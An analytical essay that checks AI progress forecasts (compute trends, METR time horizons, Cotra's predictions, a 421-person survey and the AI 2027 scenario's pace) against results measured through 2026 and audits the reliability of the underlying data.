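An accurate compute forecast provides no evidence about how much compute a capability needs. For example, one milestone in Carey's 2018 analysis was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 nearly reached. A 2018 prediction that a run of this size would take place in 2025 would have been an excellent compute forecast. But Carey's milestone corresponds to adult human intelligence only if the AI learns as efficiently as a brain does, and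 we can't tell whether it does from the size of the run.

The estimates Carey collected for this milestone ranged from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days, more than eleven orders of magnitude. If compute grows 5-fold a year, it takes over 16 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters much less. If transformative AI needed a million times Grok 4's compute, reaching it would take about 8 years at 6-fold annual growth and 10 years at 4-fold, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. Better compute forecasts could remove that two-year difference, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how much compute the milestone requires.

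People also disagreed about what the 2018 data implied. Brockman used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If five years of progress took 300,000 times more compute, each improvement may have required more compute than people had realized, and progress might slow once compute could no longer grow so fast. Both accepted the compute figures but disagreed about how much progress additional compute produces.

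To settle that question, forecasters need independent measurements of compute and performance for the same models. These aren't always available. Epoch AI, for example, inferred Claude 3 Opus's training compute from its benchmark scores, so that estimate can't be used to test how well compute predicts those scores.

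## Benchmark and time-horizon forecasts against later results

Forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons directly address what AI will be able to do, which compute forecasts leave open. By the end of 2026, several of these forecasts were old enough to test against later results.

### METR's seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues published their time-horizon trend in March 2025 and later extended it to o3. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They also saw signs of a faster pace, since o3 lay well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Cotra later took a shorter doubling time from the paper, 118 days for the period since 2024.

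Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the long-run rate and the fastest of these rates give the following forecasts:

| Model | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 118 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.9 hours | 10.4 hours | About 12 hours |
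| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 13 hours | 56 hours | About 40 hours |

The last measurement is the least precise. Faisal, relying on a report in The Information, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. The table lists this as 40 hours and dates it to METR's November update. METR also changed its task set during this period.

In August 2025 the slower rate looked right, or even a little too fast. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled some reasonably compelling arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by then, and noted that they hadn't. Fifteen months later, the slower rate's forecast was too low by a factor of three and the faster rate's was too high by a factor of 1.4. Anyone who had used GPT-5 alone to choose between the rates would have picked the less accurate one. The slower rate did worse even though the comparison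 favoured it by starting from a model already above the long-run line.

The paper's forecast for a month-long horizon, between mid-2028 and mid-2031, now looks too late. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings. AIs would get there around July 2027 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and in January 2028 even at the old one of 207 days. The doubling time would have to lengthen to nine months or more for the milestone to fall within the paper's range.

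The way METR assigns lengths to its tasks probably doesn't explain the faster pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several other ways of handling the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though one possible bias remains untested. The unusually easy gains that Fithian found below about 30 minutes can't explain the growth since April 2025 either, because o3's time horizon was already above that range.

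However, a month-long horizon might mean less than it seemed to in 2025. Cotra points out that people can usefully divide a month-long software project, unlike a one-hour debugging task, into parts and work on them in parallel. If AIs that handle 80-hour tasks could run much larger projects this way, measured horizons might rise sharply after reaching a few weeks, and a constant doubling time would no longer fit. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

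### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how much an extrapolation can depend on the years it is fitted to. The best measured horizon in January was about 5 hours. If horizons double every d months, then a year later

horizon = 5 hours × 2^(12/d)

Cotra worked through three values of d after the forecast had already begun to look too low:

| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
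|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.7 | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 3.9 months | 3.1 | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 3.4 | 54 hours |

All three rows use the same kind of curve and the same starting value, but the choice of years to include changes the answer more than threefold.

The published median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling time of 5.3 months, a compromise between the long-run and recent rates. The 80th percentile of 40 hours corresponds to a doubling time of four months, roughly the rate since 2024, so Cotra gave only about a 20% chance that horizons would keep growing that fast. Cotra later thought both numbers should have been higher, and that growth over the previous year would have been a better guide than growth over the previous seven years.

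A smaller error had the same effect. Cotra treated the 5-hour measurement as the value for the start of January, but it applied to 24 November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Adding the extra five weeks of growth raises the three results to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach 24 hours by September. If it doubled every 3.5 months, it would reach about 100 hours by the end of December. In March, Cotra published a new guess of over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

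With a few weeks of 2026 left, the reported figure of about 40 hours is 1.7 times the January median and at most two-fifths of the March guess. METR may yet report a longer horizon for a newer model, but so far the revision seems to have been in the right direction but too large. This may be partly because an extrapolation from one measurement carries that measurement's error forward. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 8 hours, the same calculation gives 68 hours for December instead of 100.

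Errors on different scales are easier to compare when converted into time. Getting from 24 hours to 40 takes about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the current pace. In the same set of January forecasts, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the top ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, in line with its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166. The 3-point shortfall is a little over two months of progress, and newer models may have closed some of it. Measured in months, the factor-of-1.7 error and the 3-point error are about the same size, though in opposite directions.

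### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest collected one-year forecasts from many more people. Around the end of 2024, 421 respondents forecast where five benchmarks and several other measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made them much more bullish than AI researchers in general.

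| Question | Latest value, including o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
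| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. Most of that advantage came from Cybench and OSWorld, where scores rose by almost 50 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was only 2 points closer than a forecast of no change.

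The near-perfect result on FrontierMath is partly due to timing. The best score was 2% until late December, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. Cotra, who came third overall in the survey, answered a week before the announcement and underestimated progress on FrontierMath while overestimating it on almost every other benchmark. The RE-Bench result is also less exact than it looks, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

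The written explanations suggest why the group missed on Cybench. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some extrapolated a steep rise almost to the benchmark's ceiling, but scores levelled off sooner. A simple trend extrapolation would have improved the Cybench forecasts, but it wouldn't have shown where SWE-bench Verified scores would level off.

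Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together as models improve, so the benchmarks are also not five independent tests. The survey is good evidence that informed people could forecast one year of benchmark progress, but that year had no surprise as large as o3.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same forecasters did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and about half of that error came from an outdated starting value. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting value. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, which accounts for the rest of the error.

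Cotra had also expected revenue to roughly triple, to $17 billion. For December 2026, Cotra's median is $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. The 80th percentile is five times the 20th, compared with less than three times for the time horizon. A wider range seems right for revenue, which depends on prices and customers as well as on what AI can do.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. If each forecast is scored by squaring the gap between its probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1, the average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting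 skill, but the low figure for chemical and biological risks fits another result that Epoch AI cites, in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biology.

The respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. So they weren't consistently too optimistic or pessimistic about AI's wider effects. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on these questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

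### Why benchmark gains carry over poorly

Better data would not fully solve the problem, because benchmark tasks differ from most work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the time horizon, already described the link between the horizon's growth and real-world impact as unclear. AI systems at the time couldn't reliably handle the work of a remote executive assistant.

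Part of the gap comes from the people METR timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled but new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an experienced maintainer between two and eight hours.

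The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In its November 2026 update, METR added work that requires more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

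If AIs did worse on realistic work by a constant factor, forecasters could correct for it by shifting the trend a few years later. Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant factor when they rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. AIs did worse on the messier tasks than on the others, but improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, though, so the result may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

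Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the rate differs too. Naam estimated the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For the best AI in September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data gave 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's gave about 9 minutes. Comparing similar models reduces the gaps to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

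Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. Some real requests may be impossible, and if more than one in five are, no AI could succeed on 80% of them. Four months of growth at one company is also weak evidence of a trend. But if real-work horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the gap will widen each year, so no fixed correction will turn a benchmark forecast into a forecast of useful work.

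Cotra forecast time horizons and the automation of AI research separately. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the expected time horizon from 24 hours to over 100 hours but kept the chance of automation at 10%, because research also takes judgment and creativity, and AIs still seemed worse than people at both.

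## Grading AI 2027 by its pace

Most of the forecasts tested so far concern one quantity at a time. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) forecast many at once by telling a dated story about a fictional leading AI company. In the story, AI takes over the company's coding around the start of 2027 and progresses to superintelligence during that year. They called the story one of many possible futures. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. They also thought some details were improbable. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving one detail about the AIs' goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

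Grading AI 2027 as simply right or wrong would reveal little, because its authors expected real events to happen later than in the scenario. They instead ask how fast events are progressing relative to the scenario's timeline.

### Turning a story into a speed

The method that Lifland and Kokotajlo describe has four steps. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it or going in a different direction. If they are roughly following it, the forecaster estimates their speed relative to the trajectory and adjusts the remaining dates. For one indicator, the speed is

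pace = months the scenario takes to reach a level ÷ months reality takes to reach it

For example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, between two and three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace was about 0.4. The new date for any later event is then

months after publication = months in the scenario ÷ pace

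The takeoff in AI 2027 begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and runs to the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32 and the 33 become 51, so the takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. It would start 11 months late and last about a year and a half instead of a year.

### The February 2026 grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo first applied the method to data up to the end of 2025. They put the overall pace at about 65%, with large differences between indicators.

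| Indicator | AI 2027 | Reality | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Published graph | | 0.66 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Corrected trajectory | | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
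| Compute | | | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Speed-up of software research from AI | | About the level the scenario started from | Far behind |

SWE-bench Verified scores had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. The exception for compute is based on a best guess that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

### How the averaging changes the answer

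The 65% figure depends on how the grades are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo summarized each category before combining them, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

| Pace | Method | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | By category, low | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 66% | By category, high | November 2027 | Mid-2029 |
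| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The methods give such different results because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 0.53 to give the overall mean of 0.75. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer categories because most of their uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute buys, and they can track capability directly. That seems a good reason, but the forecaster still has to choose the categories, and splitting one in two would change the result.

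Averaging speeds also gives a different answer from averaging dates. If one indicator moves at the scenario's pace and another at half that pace, their average pace of 0.75 puts the takeoff 28 months after publication. Calculating a separate date for each indicator gives 21 and 42 months, which average 31.5. If the takeoff can't begin until both indicators reach the required level, it begins after 42 months. The right way to combine the indicators depends on how they contribute to the takeoff, which the grading doesn't test.

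### From 65% to five months ahead

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the 65% pace to project that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated the pace at 70% to 90%, and projected that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace.

Not all of this increase came from faster AI progress. The forecasters also dropped old predictions about mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 compute. Dropping SWE-bench Verified removed one of the worst grades. They also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's compute budget for lack of data, and began grading the research speed-up separately for public and internal AI systems. Removing old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but measuring the change since February would require grading the same predictions both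 times.

AI 2027's biggest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, an error the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey also made. The survey that AI 2027's forecasters had chosen to measure this showed no progress. That gives a pace of zero, and dividing by it to project later events would postpone them forever. AI 2027's forecasters suspect that they chose a poor measure, since AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but a critic could suspect that any forecaster who changes a measure after a miss is trying to improve the grade.

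In November, the research speed-up went from one of the slowest indicators to one of the fastest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (roughly 2^0.8) and calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

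By November 2026, 19 months after publication, this indicator had reached the scenario's level for month 24, a pace of about 1.26. Applying that pace to the start of the takeoff gives August 2026, which had already passed. In that month, the three forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. So an indicator can be ahead of schedule without the milestone being ahead by the same factor.

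The five-month lead is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and its estimate covers only one company. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in the compute used for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7-fold, and the lead shrinks or disappears.

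### Whether reality has one speed

The grades don't support the premise that all the indicators move at the same speed. At the end of 2025, revenue was ahead of the scenario and the valuation was well behind it, although both measure the same company's commercial success. A pace of 65% therefore summarizes several speeds, and the spread between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrow range of 58% to 66%.

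The second premise is that the pace stays constant, meaning that reality follows the same curve as the scenario, only more slowly. This allows for acceleration, because progress in the scenario itself accelerates. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found an acceleration at Anthropic relative to March 2024 to October 2025. The February grades used data that ended in December 2025, so the 65% figure comes mostly from the slower period. Epoch AI's backtest also pointed to an acceleration.

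A change of pace can soon shift the projected takeoff date. At a pace of 0.65, progress in the nine months to the end of 2025 covers 5.9 months of the scenario, leaving 15.1 scenario months until the takeoff. If progress then speeds up to match the scenario, the takeoff begins in April 2027, eight months earlier than if the pace stayed at 0.65.

The pace could also fall. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which a simple stretch ignores. To account for this, they adjusted the AI Futures Model until it reproduced the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved the takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model doesn't include AI's help with designing better hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

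The stretch also assumes that whatever delayed coding automation will prolong the takeoff by the same factor, which needn't be true. A company might take longer than expected to automate coding because its AIs are unreliable, then improve them very quickly once it solves that problem. Kokotajlo's median for the length of the takeoff was about one year, half of what the adjusted method gave.

### The graph error

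Time horizons have two grades because of a mistake in a published graph. In April 2025 the forecasters shared a graph of a trajectory that rose faster than their model implied. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that trajectory predicted. The forecasters later replaced it with a central trajectory from the model's simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the date in the scenario. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the new trajectory predicted.

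A forward test of the published forecast should use 0.66, because that grade is based on the graph readers saw. The corrected trajectory is useful for testing the underlying model, which existed at the time. But the forecasters chose that trajectory after seeing some of the results, and many different simulations reach the same milestone in March 2027.

Their newer model makes the problem larger. For a world moving at the speed of *AI 2027*, the old model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. A trajectory they made by hand with the new model gives about a working year (2,000 hours). The same measurement could therefore be on schedule by one model and far behind by the other. Judging the pace of time horizons depends on a theory of how long a horizon full coding automation requires.

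Grading the scenario against time horizons measured on benchmarks may also be generous. The horizons in the original scenario were 111 and 114 times longer than those Naam estimated for real work at OpenAI and Google. These ratios have the same weaknesses as Naam's other comparisons, but even a much smaller gap would lower the grade considerably.

### A late start and a slow pace

The grade for the research speed-up has a different problem because the forecasters later revised its starting point. *AI 2027* was written before METR's trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down. After the trial, the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began. Their revised estimates put the speed-up at the end of 2025 at about the level they had originally assumed for early 2025.

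In an invented example, the scenario's speed-up rises from 1.2 to 1.4 over a year, while the real speed-up rises from 1.05 to 1.2. The pace is zero if judged by level, because the real speed-up has only reached the scenario's starting point. It is 0.75 if judged by gain, because the real speed-up rose by 0.15 of the expected 0.20.

A lower starting point delays every later event by the same amount. If reality starts nine months behind the scenario and then moves at the scenario's speed, it reaches the scenario's January 2027 level in October 2027. Treating the same gap as a slower pace makes the delay grow every month. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project suggested that its grading had arguably been unfairly harsh on this point. In its August update, it agreed that reality was behind but conceded that "pace" was a less natural description of this gap.

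### Grades from other people

Outside checks are useful because forecasters can grade themselves too kindly or too harshly, but these checks have used looser standards. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that reality was about one month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. This was generous, since the best SWE-bench Verified score was still below 85% at the end of the year. A one-month delay so soon after publication also implies a slower pace. Taking six months to cover five months of predicted progress is a pace of 0.83, which would move the takeoff from January to May 2027.

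Grading the non-numerical predictions takes even more judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of those for 2025 on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They acknowledged that some were easy, and that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The August update describes the scenario's account of mid-2026 as less accurate, because China did not appear to have consolidated its AI projects.

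FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had worked on the original timelines, acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many details of a story were right or how close they were, but it still finds striking parallels. In the scenario, training an AI to code also makes it a good hacker, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The scenario was specific about how that capability would arise, but other parallels are looser, such as the update's comparison between the sidelining of "AI safety sympathizers" within the fictional company and the US government's blacklisting of Anthropic. Because a long story has many passages that could match some event, a fair count would also have to include the passages that match nothing.

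A pace of 70% to 90% is a small error compared with those of other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. AI company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what those leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months, which amounts to a pace of about 33% to 100%.

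### Three anchors and one group of forecasters

The forecasters use the pace to supplement the AI Futures Model, which needs an estimate of how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The model's original version estimated this from time horizons, by calculating the effective compute at which AI would reach the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

This anchor has two weaknesses, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August. Nobody knows what horizon the Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. People also disagree about how sharply horizons will accelerate as effective compute grows. Changing the required horizon can move the forecast even if the trend stays the same. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the capability required for the milestone. At a doubling time of four months, cutting the required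 horizon from three years to one would bring the date forward by more than six months.

The August update added coding uplift and revenue as alternative anchors. The forecasters prefer uplift because they are less uncertain about what value corresponds to the Automated Coder, but its trend is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff estimated uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, so (uplift − 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual capability trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months after considering other researchers' opinions.

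A survey by METR (2026) suggests a slower trend. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, which implies that the gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubled about every seven months. Value isn't the same as coding speed, and both surveys rely on self-reports. But a doubling time of seven months would move Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from spring 2028 to early 2029, while a doubling time of 3.5 months would move it to November 2027.

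The revenue anchor relates the leading company's revenue to the ECI. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project blog objected that competition could hold revenue down, or that spending on corporate trials could inflate it.

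All three anchors gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and "somewhat encouraging". How encouraging it should be depends on whether the anchors' errors are independent. If three estimates each have a standard error of s and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a standard error of

s × √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

If s is 24 months, the average has an error of 14 months with no correlation and 22 months with a correlation of 0.8, which is hardly better than using one anchor.

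The correlation is probably high. The same people chose the threshold for each anchor, and they already had opinions about when the Automated Coder would arrive. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters. Each anchor also feeds into the same model of how fast effective compute grows and how automation speeds up research. If that model underestimates the pace of progress, all three dates will be too late.

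Kokotajlo treated the pace of *AI 2027* as a fourth source of agreement and moved the forecast one month earlier because of it. But many of the same people wrote the scenario, chose its indicators and estimated the research speed-up used to grade it. In a more independent test, separate groups would set the threshold for each anchor without seeing each other's dates.

The agreement was weak evidence against a shared error. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues reported that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May produced later dates. The new forecast therefore relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the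 forecasters couldn't determine which of the model's assumptions was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

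## How reliable the data used for checking are

All of these tests compare forecasts with published figures, most of which are themselves estimates. An estimate can be wrong when first published, and its publisher may revise it later. Either can change a forecast's grade even though neither the forecast nor AI has changed.

### Few models have both measurements

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. Costa instead audited the data up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 AI systems, some closed and some open-weight (anyone can download the weights).

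| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With a training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

A forecaster can test how time horizons depend on compute only on models that have figures for both, and there are seven of these. The gaps aren't random, because developers decide whether to disclose compute. The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed system from 2026 in the audit, and a relationship fitted to the other models may not hold for these 19.

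The measurements also come from few sources. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Those 52 appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 models, and counting each model once would still leave METR's share at 58%. A flaw in METR's tasks would therefore affect the measurements of all 26 models.

Costa chose the systems partly because they had the records the original analysis needed, and lists four known systems that the audit leaves out. The percentages therefore describe this sample, not the whole public record. For example, the count for open-weight models is zero because Costa used only version 1.1 of METR's task suite. METR published horizons for DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and several other open-weight models using an older version. The real overlap is probably larger than seven if forecasters can put the two versions on one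 scale.

### How error enters a time horizon

METR's version 1.1 suite has about 230 tasks, grouped into 80 families by similarity. METR rates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it under timed conditions, or uses a researcher's estimate if nobody has done so. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have times from people who completed them.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that about 80% of completion times from single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimates at 12 hours could easily take from 3 to 48 hours.

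Errors in the listed task times don't average out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest listed times include an unusual number of overestimates. An AI that solves an overestimated task gets credit for longer work than it did. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task times, measured how much the time horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very imprecise, though, and METR couldn't rule out a correction of anything from zero to 60%.

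METR fits this curve to each AI's successes and failures:

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two parameters:

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes and the 50% horizon about 12 hours, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. If β were 0.7 and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 50% horizon would be about 8.5 hours. A small error in the slope therefore changes the estimated 50% horizon a lot for strong models, since there are few long tasks with which to measure where their success rate falls to 50%.

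Very easy tasks can distort the slope of the fitted curve. The curve implies that a strong AI almost never fails a task that takes a person a minute, but real AIs sometimes do, and those failures make the fit shallower. When METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better.

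METR also tried other curves, and their 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. When METR withheld each family of tasks in turn and predicted the results on it, the most accurate curve used the same slope for every AI and put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. This doesn't show that 8 hours is correct, but a forecaster could defend either number.

METR thinks the largest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when the publicly available tasks are removed. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine learning tasks of a kind at which Opus 4.6 is particularly good. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the answers.

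METR accounts for the choice of tasks by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. This produced the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is 3.6 doublings above the lower end, which equals 13 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The interval doesn't account for errors in the task times or for the choice of curve.

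*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's measurements show the trend over several years but not over shorter periods. For example, the confidence intervals for the time horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the problem because both models attempted many of the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise both horizons, so it would affect the difference between them less than it affected either one. Still, the data are too noisy for one new measurement to settle much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four different growth curves fit even the whole series equally well.

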